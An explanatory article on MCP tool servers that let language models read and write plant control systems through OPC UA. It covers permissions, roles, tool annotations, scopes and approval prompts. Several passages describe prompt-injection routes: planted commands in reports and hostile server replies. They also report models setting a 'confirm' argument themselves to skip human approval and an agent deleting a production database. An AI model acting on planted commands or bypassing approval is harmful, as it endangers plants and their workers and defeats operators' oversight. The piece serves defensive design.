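# Tool servers that let language models read and write industrial control systems

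## How a language model comes to operate control equipment

Tool servers for industrial control are programs that let a language model read and, in many cases, change data in a plant's control system. The model only produces text, and the tool server turns some of that text into requests on the plant network, such as requests to read a temperature, change a heater's target or start a machine. The common standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a program offer named functions, or tools, to a language-model application. Anthropic published it in late 2024, and suppliers of industrial software adopted it within a year. Inductive Automation (2025), which makes the Ignition platform for supervising plants, previewed a proof-of-concept module that would give AI systems access to live plant data, databases and configuration management through MCP. The company planned to release the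 module in 2026.

Language models have mostly worked at a distance from industrial machinery. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts a plant's systems into levels: field devices at level 0, controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. It puts the typical language model at the top, where it might work on data exported from the plant. A tool server connected to a controller carries the model's requests down to level 1.

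### The parts of a control system

In a food factory, a sensor measures the temperature of the liquid in a heated tank. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and opens or closes a steam valve to bring the temperature to that value. The valve is an actuator, the part that acts on the process. The sensor, controller and actuator form a control loop, which runs without human attention. The cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 guide to operational technology security from NIST, the US standards institute. Operational technology is the industry's term for computers that run physical equipment.

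The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Operators watch the process and change setpoints from a screen. On a larger site, that screen is part of a SCADA system, supervisory software that gathers data from many controllers and sends commands back to them. Engineers write the PLC's program in separate engineering software on their own workstation, then load it into the controller. A database called a historian stores time-stamped measurements, so that people can look up what the tank did on an earlier day.

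An operator can change the temperature the loop holds by changing its setpoint, while an engineer who changes the program alters how the loop behaves or removes it.

These products come from different manufacturers and store their data in different formats. OPC UA, a widely used industrial standard, gives them a common interface. An OPC UA server, which often runs on the PLC itself, presents the equipment as a collection of nodes. Each node is an addressable measured value, setpoint, or method that a program can run. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, connected language models to a Siemens S7-1500 PLC. Its temperature node held a whole number and had the identifier "ns=4;i=12", meaning item 12 in namespace 4. To use the nodes, a program first opens a session, which is a logged-in connection with one identity. It can then browse, read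 and write to the nodes or call their methods, as far as the permissions on each node allow.

### One question through the chain

Suppose someone at the factory asks an assistant why tank 3 is so warm. Before the model receives the question, the client (the application that runs the model) requests a list of available tools from the tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies the format of this list, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema defining the arguments the tool expects. The client sends the model this list with the question.

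Here is a simplified definition, based on the code of an open-source OPC UA tool server in the directory of Glama:

```json
{
  "name": "read_opcua_node",
  "description": "Read the value of an OPC UA node",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "node_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["node_id"]
  }
}
```

The model has no connection to the plant. It produces the name of a tool and the arguments for it, and the client sends them on:

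```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_opcua_node",
    "arguments": { "node_id": "ns=2;i=3" }
  }
}
```

From here on the software is conventional. The tool server opened a connection to the OPC UA server when it started. It uses that connection to read the node's value and puts the value in a line of text: "Node ns=2;i=3 value: 75". The client passes the line to the model, which either answers the user or calls another tool.

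The model also needs to know what each node represents. The server in Glama's directory has a browsing tool that lists the nodes under a given node, so a model can search for the right one. Hofmann and colleagues instead put a dictionary of names and identifiers into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They also put the machine's address and login details there, so the credentials passed through the model as text. With either method, the model could read tank 3's measured temperature of 74.8 degrees and its setpoint of 75, and reply that the tank is warm because its setpoint is 75 degrees.

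The user now types: lower the setpoint to 60. The same server has a second tool, and the call looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "write_opcua_node",
    "arguments": { "node_id": "ns=2;i=3", "value": "60" }
  }
}
```

The call that writes the setpoint has a different tool name from the call that read it, and it takes one more argument. Both calls use the same node and the same connection to the control system. PyPI's *opcua-mcp* documents a package whose tools have the same two names. Its examples include a user's request for a node's value, followed immediately by a request to set a node to 100.

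The server's write function fetches the node's current value to learn its type, converts the text "60" into a number and writes it. It does not check that the number is within a safe range or wait for anyone to confirm. MCP recommends that the client handle confirmation, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives consent and authorization decisions to the application that hosts the model. If the write completes without an error, the server returns "Successfully wrote 60 to node ns=2;i=3". Checking whether the tank is cooling requires another read.

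Hofmann and colleagues measured how often models fill in such calls correctly. They gave five models 50 commands each for a PLC with four parameters and counted a command as correct only if the model handled every affected parameter correctly. Besides tools for reading and writing, the models had one for relative changes, so they would not have to do arithmetic. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 commands right, GPT-5 mini 49, and the two open-weight models 45 each. Most errors were wrong signs. On a command to reduce the motor speed by 10, GPT-5 chose the right tool and node but passed 10 where the tool needed −10, so the speed went up. Qwen3 applied an increase of 20 twice. GPT-5 nano took "drop motorspeed 5" to mean a speed of 5.

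Those calls were well formed, so a check on the tool name, node and data type would have passed them all. GPT-5 mini's only scored failure was asking the user what the command meant, which a plant operator would probably count in its favour. The models date from 2025 and the test had only 50 commands, so the rates may not carry over to current systems.

In older documentation, "session" can mean either an MCP session or the tool server's login to the control system. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed MCP sessions, and each request now carries everything the server needs to process it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool server still logs in to the control system, and that login determines what the control system will accept.

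### Five kinds of write

Lowering a setpoint is only one way to change a plant. OPC UA itself keeps several apart. IEC 62541-4, the edition of its services that the international electrical standards body publishes, lists Read, HistoryRead, Write, HistoryUpdate and Call separately, and OPC Foundation's *4.1 Service Set model* describes a further group of services that add, modify and delete nodes. SCADA platforms and engineering software have their own interfaces on top of that. For the tank, the possible changes look like this:

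| Kind of write | Example at the tank | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Lower the setpoint from 75 to 60 | OPC UA Write, or the SCADA system |
| Method call | Start the cleaning sequence | OPC UA Call |
| Historical record | Replace or delete last night's readings | OPC UA HistoryUpdate, or the historian's own interface |
| Configuration | Move an alarm limit, add or remove a node | SCADA configuration, or OPC UA node management |
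| Controller program or operating mode | Load new heating logic, stop the PLC | Engineering software |

Once a program calls a method, it runs to completion, and a single call can start a long series of machine movements. A change to the historical record doesn't move any equipment, but engineers later rely on that record, and a model uses it to answer questions such as what the temperature was last night. A configuration change may go unnoticed for weeks, for example until a tank overheats and its alarm doesn't sound.

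Changes to the controller's program have the widest effect, because the program determines what the PLC does with every setpoint it receives afterwards. An old and simple barrier to such changes is the key switch found on many PLCs. NIST advises plants to leave it in the "Run" position unless someone is actively programming the controller. Where the switch works as a hardware lock, a network message cannot change its position.

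The five kinds describe the route a change takes, which is a poor guide to its physical effect. Hofmann and colleagues moved their system from the test bench to a spray-coating machine with a robot arm. One of the machine's nodes is a text variable for actions. When a tool writes "Apply Coating" to it, the PLC detects the phrase and sends the robot its job. This is a value write, like changing a setpoint, but it starts a machine. A plant that barred its assistant from calling methods but let it write values would have allowed this command.

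### Advice, write capability and three places to stop a write

An advisory deployment is an installation whose declared purpose is to inform or recommend, while people make the changes. CISA's guidance includes such a use among its level 3 examples, in which a model gives recommendations to support operators' decisions. Write capability is the technical ability to change a value, a configuration, a program or an operating state, whether or not anyone uses it. One installation can easily have both, because the first term describes an intention and the second describes software and logins. For example, a factory might buy the tank assistant to explain temperatures and get a tool server that includes `write_opcua_node` among its tools.

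The layout of older monitoring systems kept them advisory. In the typical case NIST describes, sensor values go to a station where a person analyses them, and there is generally no direct connection between the sensors and any actuator. A tool server usually works over a connection that can carry both read and write requests, so something else has to prevent writes. That could be the instruction to the model, the tool filter or the session permission.

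An instruction might be a line in the system prompt telling the model to recommend changes but never make them. This influences the model's behavior but does not remove its ability to make changes. If the model misreads a request or reads a document containing planted commands (prompt injection), it can still produce a forbidden call, and the tool server will process that call like any other.

A tool filter acts on the list of tools. If the tool server leaves the write tool out, or the client hides it, the model has nothing of that name to call. MCP also lets a server return different lists to callers with different authorization, so that one server could offer the control room more than it offers the office. (Tools can carry annotations that describe their behaviour too, but these are only descriptions, and clients must distrust them unless they trust the server.)

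Which program does the filtering matters a good deal. Hofmann and colleagues recommend hosting the tools centrally so that language models in any department can read and write OPC UA nodes. In that arrangement, a filter in the maintenance department's client does not restrict the planning department's client. Another weakness is that filters allow or block whole tools. Allowing a tool that runs arbitrary commands therefore allows every write those commands can perform, whatever the tool's name suggests.

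The control system sets each session's permissions. According to the OPC Foundation, the OPC UA server assigns roles to a session when a program opens it, and those roles determine what the session can do. The prompt, tool and client do not change these permissions. If the tank assistant's login can only read, the call to write "60" still reaches the server, which rejects it and returns an error message.

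OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software-security organisation's list of risks for language-model applications, divides the problem in a related way, into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Functionality corresponds to the tools and permissions to the session. Its example of excessive permissions resembles the tank example: a tool meant for reading connects to a database under an identity that can also update, insert and delete. Autonomy concerns whether a person approves a high-impact action before it happens, which is separate from what the prompt tells the model. OWASP advises putting authorization in the downstream system and not relying on a language model to decide what it may do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026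 edition of the list. The magazine attributes the rise to practitioners' view of the threat, so the new ranking is weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

For an installation that only advises, OWASP's recommendation amounts to a read-only login. The login restricts only the systems behind it, so a second connection to the historian or the engineering software needs to be read-only too. The recommendation is also little help once a plant lets the assistant change some values, because permission to write the setpoint of tank 3 allows 600 degrees as well as 60 unless an engineer has set a limit at a lower level of the control system.

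## Who may write in OPC UA, and whose permissions a tool server uses

When the tank assistant sends "60" to an OPC UA server, the write succeeds only if the setpoint's node is writable and the session has permission to write to it. Whether the node is writable is the same for every user, but the session's permission depends on the login. Behind a tool server, that login often belongs to the program rather than the person typing, so the assistant may not be using that person's permissions.

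### How to read an access mask

Every variable node in OPC UA has an AccessLevel attribute, a single byte in which each bit stands for one kind of access. The table follows the OPC Foundation's specification clause *8.57 AccessLevelType* and shows the masks 1 and 3 written out.

| Bit | Worth | Meaning when the bit is 1 | Mask 1 | Mask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | CurrentRead: the current value is readable | 1 | 1 |
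| 1 | 2 | CurrentWrite: the current value is writable | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | HistoryRead: the stored values are readable | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | HistoryWrite: the stored values are writable | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | SemanticChange: the value helps define its parent node and may change | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | StatusWrite: a client can write any quality status with the value | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 64 | TimestampWrite: a client can write any source timestamp with the value | 0 | 0 |
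| 7 | 128 | Reserved, always 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mask of 1 only lets a client read the current value. A mask of 3 (1 + 2) also lets it write the current value, but gives no access to the history. A mask of 9 (1 + 8) lets a client read the current value and change the history, but not write the current value. A tool that checked only bit 1 would list a node with this mask as read-only, even though its history can be changed.

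AccessLevel is the same for every user. Another attribute, UserAccessLevel, uses the same bits to show what the current user may do. According to the OPC Foundation's *5 Standard NodeClasses*, it can narrow what AccessLevel allows but not widen it. The tank's measured temperature might have an AccessLevel of 1, so that even an administrator can't overwrite it. The setpoint might have an AccessLevel of 3, with a UserAccessLevel of 3 for an operator and 1 for someone who only monitors the tank.

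Suppose the assistant tries to write 60. If it writes to the measured temperature by mistake, the OPC UA server returns Bad_NotWritable, the code that the OPC Foundation's *7.38.2 Common StatusCodes* gives for a node whose access level does not allow writing. If it writes to the setpoint through the watcher's session, the server returns Bad_UserAccessDenied. Through the operator's session, the write succeeds if the value passes the server's other checks. The difference between the two errors matters when reading a tool server's log, because switching to a login with more permissions resolves Bad_UserAccessDenied but not Bad_NotWritable.

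Some developers have found the distinction unclear. Green (2017), in *Status code to return when writing the value of a read-only variable*, asked on the OPC Foundation's forum which error a server should return. Paul Hunkar replied that a server would typically check whether the variable is writable before it checks the user's permissions. A second developer in the thread had a product with no writable nodes, and the Foundation's conformance test reported errors because it expected some. Hunkar acknowledged the fault in the test and said a fix was planned.

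Permission to write doesn't restrict which values a client may send, but an OPC UA server can apply its own limits. The OPC Foundation's *5.11.4 Write* lets the server reject a value with Bad_OutOfRange if it has the right type but breaks a restriction built into the server. The server can also accept the request but trim the value, returning Good_Clamped, or return Good_CompletesAsynchronously when it has passed the value to an intermediate system and doesn't know whether it reached the device. Both Good codes count as success, so a tool server that answers every error-free write with the same sentence would report to the model that the setpoint is 600 even if the server had trimmed it to 90.

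The masks are only a guide. An OPC UA server often stands in front of another system, and if it cannot determine from that system whether a variable is writable, the Foundation says it should report the variable as readable and writable, forward any request and return the result. If it has no information about users' rights, it repeats AccessLevel as UserAccessLevel. A session may therefore see a value of 3 (readable and writable) on nodes where its reads or writes would be refused. The Foundation also warns clients against relying on UserAccessLevel, since the server's rules may have changed before the attribute is updated. To find out what the assistant's login can do, an engineer has to try a write, preferably on a test system.

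Someone chose each of these masks, possibly years before the plant had an assistant. The OPC Foundation's *9.3.2 Access Level* requires read-only access for controller variables that the programmer has declared constant. For all other variables, the standard for PLC programming languages has no keyword for OPC UA access, and the setting depends on the manufacturer's engineering software. If an engineer made a variable writable for an operator's screen, it also became writable for every later session with the necessary permission.

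### Refusing Write does not make a session read-only

OPC UA keeps its finer permissions in another attribute, RolePermissions, which lists each role, such as operator or engineer, with a mask of what that role may do to the node. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.2.9 RolePermissions*, a node without such a list uses the default for its namespace, the group of nodes that share a number like the "ns=2" in the tank's address. Only administrators may read these lists, although a server can show each session its own permissions.

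The mask has 17 defined bits, numbered 0 to 16 in the OPC Foundation's *8.55 PermissionType*. Several of them allow changes:

| Change | Service that carries it | Permission (bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the tank's setpoint | Write | Write (6) |
| Start the cleaning sequence | Call | Call (12) |
| Insert, replace or delete stored readings | HistoryUpdate | InsertHistory (8), ModifyHistory (9), DeleteHistory (10) |
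| Add or delete a node | Node management | AddNode (16), DeleteNode (15) |
| Change a node's description | Write, to another attribute | WriteAttribute (2) |
| Change which roles may write the setpoint | Write, to RolePermissions | WriteRolePermissions (3) |

Suppose an administrator starts from a namespace default with all 17 permission bits set (131,071) and removes Write (64), leaving 131,007. A session with that mask cannot lower the setpoint, but it can still start the cleaning sequence, delete last night's readings and remove nodes. Where RolePermissions is writable, it can also restore the Write permission to its own role. A mask for reading needs only Browse (1), Read (32), ReadHistory (128) and ReceiveEvents (2,048), which add up to 2,209.

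Methods have no AccessLevel, so they need a separate check. They have two true-or-false attributes instead. Executable applies to everyone, while UserExecutable applies to the current user and must be false whenever Executable is false. The Foundation again tells a server that cannot determine whether a method is executable to report that it is. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.12.2.4 StatusCodes*, a call to a blocked method fails with Bad_NotExecutable, and a call can also return Bad_UserAccessDenied. The Call permission must be present on both the method and the object it belongs to, so an administrator can stop the assistant from cleaning tank 3 by removing it from either.

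A method runs inside the server or the controller, so the cleaning sequence can open valves whose nodes the caller has no permission to write directly. A survey of an assistant's permissions would miss this indirect access if it listed only writable variables.

History has a similar trap. The OPC Foundation's *5.11.5 HistoryUpdate* allows three actions, insert, replace and delete, and each has its own permission. AccessLevel has a single HistoryWrite bit for all three, so the mask cannot show whether a session may only add missing readings or also erase existing ones. (Historians often add write rights of their own.)

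### Identities and roles

A client can open a session anonymously, with a user name and password, or with a certificate that identifies the user. The client program may also have its own certificate, which identifies the application regardless of who is using it. The OPC UA server uses this information to determine the session's roles. Under the OPC Foundation's *4.9 Roles*, every session gets the Anonymous role. It also gets AuthenticatedUser if the client has identified a user, and TrustedApplication if the program has a trusted certificate and at least signs its messages. The plant can configure rules that assign further roles based on the user, the application or the network address of the connection.

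The OPC Foundation suggests permissions for nine well-known roles. Anonymous users may read little beyond the server's own status and type definitions, so they could not see the tank's temperature. An Observer may browse, read live and historical data and subscribe to changes, which is about what an advisory deployment needs. An Operator may also write some live data and call some methods. An Engineer may read and write configuration data and call methods. A Supervisor may not write but may call methods, so a plant that gave its assistant this role because of its name would let it start machines. ConfigureAdmin and SecurityAdmin may change the server's general and security settings. AuthenticatedUser and TrustedApplication, which need no rule from the plant, may browse and read nodes unrelated to security.

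These are loose suggestions. OPC Labs' *OPC UA Well-Known Roles*, a toolkit maker's reference page, calls the table imprecise and notes that it never defines "live data" or "configuration data", so a setpoint could count as either. Role membership can also change while the plant runs. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-18* (2025), the part of the standard on role-based security, defines methods such as AddRole and AddIdentity, and a session with permission to call them could give a login a more privileged role.

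When a session has several roles, the server combines their permissions with a logical OR, so one role cannot remove a permission that another grants.

### Three people and one engineer

Suppose an analyst, an operator and an engineer share the tank assistant. The plant has given them the Observer, Operator and Engineer roles, respectively, and its engineers may write the setpoint too. Whoever installed the tool server gave it an engineer's user name and password, which it used to log in when it started, before anyone had sent it a request.

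| Request | Analyst's own login | Operator's own login | Engineer's own login | Any of them through the tool server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the temperature | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lower the setpoint | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Start the cleaning sequence | Refused | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Move the alarm limit | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

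The analyst types "lower the setpoint to 60", and the write succeeds. The OPC UA server did its check correctly, but it checked the engineer's permissions, not the analyst's. If it logs writes by user, it records this one under the engineer's name.

Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone with fewer permissions gets it to use its own on their behalf. An outsider could do this by planting a command in a maintenance report that the model reads, and the command would reach the plant with an engineer's permissions. Hofmann and colleagues advise hosting the tools centrally for every department, which would make the problem worse if all the departments shared one login.

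The simplest remedy is to give the tool server a separate observer login. The OPC UA server then refuses the setpoint change even when the engineer requests it, and people who want to change something use their usual screens. This is the intended result for an advisory deployment. Everyone still has the same read access, so the analyst can see whatever the observer login can see. Beckhoff, a maker of industrial controllers, gives an example of a narrower login in *Configuring security settings*, where a user called "User1" can only read one part of one control program.

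A plant that wants the operator to change setpoints through the assistant could pass each person's identity through to the control system. The tool server would open one session per person, and the last column of the table would match that person's own column. This takes more work because the client must reliably tell the tool server who is asking, and the tool server needs a credential for each person. These credentials should not go in the prompt, where Hofmann and colleagues' system put the password. Even with this setup, if the model misreads an engineer's question and writes a value, the write has all of the engineer's permissions, and the log attributes it to the engineer, who never ordered it.

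OPC UA's rules about applications can narrow that gap. In the Foundation's own example, a user called Joe may write a setpoint from a program called OperatorStation1. With the same login in a generic client, he has only the AuthenticatedUser role and cannot read a measurement. A plant could treat its tool server like the generic client, or create a role for it that allows a few chosen writes. Because a user's permissions are the sum of those from all his roles, every role that can write has to be restricted by application. Otherwise, an engineer role tied only to a user name would give that user its full write access through the tool server.

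The same example shows that a tool server's permissions can depend on where it is installed. A user called Root gets the Administrator role, which includes permission to write a node called DisableDevice, only when connecting through an address on the OPC UA server's own machine. A tool server with Root's login would lack that role on an office computer and gain it if an integrator moved the software onto the plant server.

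### What plants have configured

All this depends on the OPC UA server having roles to apply, and the OPC Foundation's *4.12 Roles* lets servers implement all, some or none of the role mechanisms.

Products differ in how much they leave to the installer. Beckhoff's example starts from a server as delivered, and its first restriction is to switch off anonymous access, which suggests that this access is on by default. *User Management of the OPC UA Server*, from the controller software company CODESYS, describes checks on both the service and the individual object, so a user with a general right to write may still be unable to write a given variable. Anonymous clients have their own group, and an administrator can grant it permissions. In an example from Unified Automation's *High Performance OPC UA Server SDK*, a toolkit for building servers, any user who logs in becomes an Observer and only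 named users become Engineers. Under such a rule, a new login for a tool server can only read until someone grants it more permissions.

Other toolkits have had the opposite default. Thomas (2017), in *cant defined different useraccesslevel than accesslevel*, asked the toolkit maker Prosys why a node would not keep a separate setting for users. Prosys replied that its Java toolkit returns the AccessLevel value for that setting unless the developer writes code to handle users. In a server built without that code, a writable setpoint would look writable to every login. The toolkit may have changed in the nine years since, but servers in plants tend to stay in service for a long time.

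In a more general account of roles, Prosys OPC also stresses that each server checks permissions itself. If a site has forty controllers that each run their own server, the observer login must be read-only on all forty.

Figures from deployed systems are harder to find, and the best-known ones are old. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) reports an internet-wide scan for OPC UA servers. It found 563 that offered anonymous access, half of those it could reach, and 493 of them accepted an anonymous session. On 33% of hosts, anonymous clients could write to more than a tenth of the nodes, including one called rSetFillLevel. The permissions the Foundation suggests for the Anonymous role are far narrower, so those hosts cannot have been using the suggested roles. The study found configuration faults on 92% of servers, but that figure also includes faults in connection security.

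The scan predates tool servers for language models, and manufacturers may have tightened their defaults since. It covered only servers exposed to the internet, whose owners may have been unusually careless. But operators who trust their firewall have less reason to switch off anonymous access, so it could be more common on servers that aren't exposed. A tool server that connects anonymously, as kukapay's open-source one does, works from inside the firewall and can write whatever the plant has left open to everyone.

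## What the Model Context Protocol tells a client about tools that write

An OPC UA server checks a write only when the request arrives, after the model has chosen a tool and the client has sent the call. The client could stop the call before sending it, provided it has information that the tool writes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers some ways to pass on that information. The current version of its specification is 2026-07-28, and the project that maintains it plans to release the next version on 30 March 2027.

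### Four optional hints

Four of the annotations that a tool can carry are true-or-false hints, which the schema from Model Context Protocol defines like this:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; false means it only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
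| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open range of outside systems, as a web search does | true |

The destructive and idempotent hints have a meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false.

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can write and make destructive changes, even if the tool only reads. If neither of the tank's tools has annotations, a client that follows the defaults has to treat a temperature reading as potentially destructive. The server's developer can distinguish the two tools by setting `readOnlyHint` to true on the reading tool.

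The protocol doesn't check a tool's hints against its code. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it, so clients must distrust annotations from servers they don't trust. When the project reviewed the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, most clients trust a server once it has been installed. Whoever installs the tank's tool server may therefore be telling the client, without knowing it, to believe the server's hints.

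Many servers give the client no tool annotations. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined 195 working servers from a random sample of the official registry. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. Seventy-two servers annotated every tool, and 122 annotated none.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted hints on 98,291 tools from remote servers. On 52.8% of the tools, `destructiveHint` came with a true `readOnlyHint`, which makes `destructiveHint` meaningless. Excluding one large publisher lowers the share to 26.0%. The census left out servers that run only on the user's own computer, so its figures may not apply to them.

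The model relies on ordinary-language descriptions to fill in its calls, and these also have faults. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers and found wrong parameter meanings in 3,449, nearly a third. The description of a tool that changes a motor's speed could, for example, present a relative change as a new target speed. These mistakes need not be deliberate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) names documentation drift as one possible cause of mismatches between a tool's description and its code.

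### Setpoints, methods and addresses

The hints were made for general software, and control equipment fits them awkwardly. These settings seem the most accurate for three tools that a plant might install:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a value to any node on one OPC UA server | false | true | false | false |
| Call any method on that server | false | true | false | false |
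| Read a node from a server at any address | true | not applicable | not applicable | true |

A tool that writes a setpoint is destructive in the protocol's sense, because a false `destructiveHint` means that the tool only adds things, and a write replaces the old value. Anyone can change 60 back to 75, but by then an hour at the wrong temperature may have spoiled the contents of the tank.

Whether the idempotent hint is true of a write tool depends on the node it writes to. Writing 60 to a setpoint twice has the same effect as writing it once. But on the coating machine that Hofmann and colleagues used, the same kind of tool can write "Apply Coating", and a second write might send the robot a second job. The maintainers of MCP say a client can safely retry an idempotent tool after a failure, so a general write tool should leave this hint false. None of the hints describes the size of a change.

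A general method-call tool is harder to describe because its annotations are part of its definition and stay the same for every call. The same tool can fetch a status report or start a cleaning sequence, depending on its arguments. Accurate annotations have to cover the riskiest method it can call, so a cautious client will ask for approval even before fetching a status report. A server can avoid this by offering a separate tool for each method, with its own name and annotations. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering annotations that a server would evaluate at run time, but the current version doesn't include them.

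The reading tool in the last row changes nothing, so `readOnlyHint` can be true. But the model chooses the address, and a planted command could make it choose one outside the plant. The tool server might then send its login to an unknown machine, and the reply, which could contain further commands, would enter the model's context. A tool author who thinks of the plant network as closed might set `openWorldHint` to false, which would remove the only warning. Even with correct hints, a client that automatically approves all read-only tools would allow the connection. An allowlist of addresses in the tool server would prevent connections to outside machines.

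### A tool list that changes

The client requests the tools with `tools/list`. In the current version, the response includes `ttlMs`, which is how long the client may reuse the list, in milliseconds. The specification's example sets it to 300,000, or five minutes. A second field, `cacheScope`, is either "public" or "private", and a shared gateway may give a public list to any caller. If the tank's tool server offers more tools to the control room than to the office, it needs to mark its lists as private, or a gateway could give the control room's list to the office.

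Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that tool lists no longer vary from one connection to another and can't change as a side effect of another request on the connection. This rules out a design in which write tools appear after the model calls an "enable writing" tool.

The list can still change over time, for example after a software update. A server that supports change notifications sends one to every client that has subscribed to them. In the previous version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2025), servers sent these notifications without a subscription. The notification doesn't describe the change, so the client has to fetch the list again. An assistant that could only read may be able to write later the same day. If a wildcard selects the tools, as Ignition allows, adding a matching tool is enough to extend the list.

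The specification recommends that clients show users which tools the model can use. It doesn't require clients to ask users again when the list grows or a tool's definition changes.

Removing a tool from the list only hides it from the model. If the tool server's code still accepts the name `write_opcua_node`, a script or a client with an old copy of the list can call the tool. A server that no longer has the tool returns an "Unknown tool" error. If the server keeps the tool for other callers, it has to check each call, and the Model Context Protocol requires servers to have proper access controls.

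A plant can also block calls at a gateway between the client and a remote tool server. Model Context Protocol now requires HTTP requests to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block `write_opcua_node` without reading the rest of the message. The tool server's developer can have an argument copied into a header too. If that argument is the node identifier, a gateway could allow writes to only a few chosen nodes. Only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values can be copied this way, so a gateway couldn't check a setpoint from a header if the tool takes it as a decimal.

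### Scopes for remote servers and logins for local ones

A remote tool server can require an access token with each request, although Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this optional. The token carries scopes, which are names for permissions. The tank's server might define `tank:read` and `tank:write`. If the analyst's client tries to write with a token that has only `tank:read`, the server should refuse with the error `insufficient_scope` and name the missing scope.

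A client acting for a user should respond to the refusal by requesting a new token that has the old scopes and the missing one. Whether the analyst gets it depends on the authorization server, which issues the tokens. For an advisory deployment, the plant needs to configure that server never to issue the write scope to the assistant.

Scopes can distinguish more than reading and writing. The specification lets a tool server set the required scopes based on a call's arguments, so the general method-call tool could require `tank:operate` for cleaning but only `tank:read` for a status report. Someone has to program that distinction, and the protocol defines no standard scope for a safe temperature range or a physical effect.

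A scope also can't show that anyone is watching the agent. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent deleting a production database with a permission that the user granted three hours earlier. The token is still valid, and the server has no standard way to require the user to log in again before the deletion.

The token applies only between the client and the tool server, which still connects to the OPC UA server with its own login. If that is an engineer's login, a mistake in checking scopes is enough to let the analyst write. The tool server can't safely rely on the client's name either, because each client reports its own name and MCP doesn't verify it.

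These authorization rules don't apply to a tool server that the client starts on the same computer and communicates with through standard input and output. Such a server gets its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. According to Stack Overflow (2026), the client and server don't explicitly authenticate each other, and the key in the environment can limit what the server may do in the systems it connects to. For the tank, that key would be an OPC UA user name and password. A tool server can add its own restrictions, as adsify does with separate policies for reading and writing.

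### Where the approval prompt sits

A client shows its approval prompt after the model produces a call and before sending it to the tool server, so the server never receives a call that the user cancels. The specification recommends that clients show the user the call's arguments at this point. In the tank example, the user would see the tool name `write_opcua_node` and the arguments `ns=2;i=3` and `60`, and would have to know that `ns=2;i=3` is the setpoint of tank 3.

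Some clients let the user choose "always allow", which turns off the approval prompt for later calls. If the choice covers the whole tool, approving a write of 60 to tank 3 also approves a write of 600, and writes to every other node the login can change. Approving a status report through the general method-call tool would also approve the cleaning sequence. If the client stores the approval under only the tool's name, the approval would remain even after an update changes what the tool does.

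The tool server can ask the user for confirmation itself, through a mechanism called elicitation. The server returns a question instead of a result, and the client shows it to the user and repeats the call with the answer. This works only if the client supports elicitation, and the specification doesn't settle whether a server should proceed or refuse when the client doesn't.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 repositories from the official registry and looked for destructive tools, meaning those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An estimated 90% of these tools had no confirmation step in the server (95% confidence interval 82 to 95). Most of the others had a check that the model could pass by itself, for example by setting an argument called `confirm` to true. In live trials with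 one coding agent and four developer toolkits, the models set this argument themselves, and no person had to approve.

The clients offered little more protection. Of 41 open-source clients and toolkits, 32 had no approval step by default, including Cline, LibreChat, n8n and all 16 toolkits. Seven, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, prompted the user before ordinary calls. Only Codex CLI had rules that took account of a destructive hint, while Qwen Code left the decision to a language model. VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked as read-only, so a false `readOnlyHint` can let a tool write without the user's approval.

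Server and client developers each seem to expect the other's software to ask for confirmation. One mapping server skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

When Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools with the 25 applications in their sample, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%, though the team could judge those only from documentation. The figures describe default settings, which a careful plant would change, and count pairs rather than actual calls. Language models did most of the classification. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models' classification of the type of confirmation for 58, but considered some of the supposedly destructive actions reversible.

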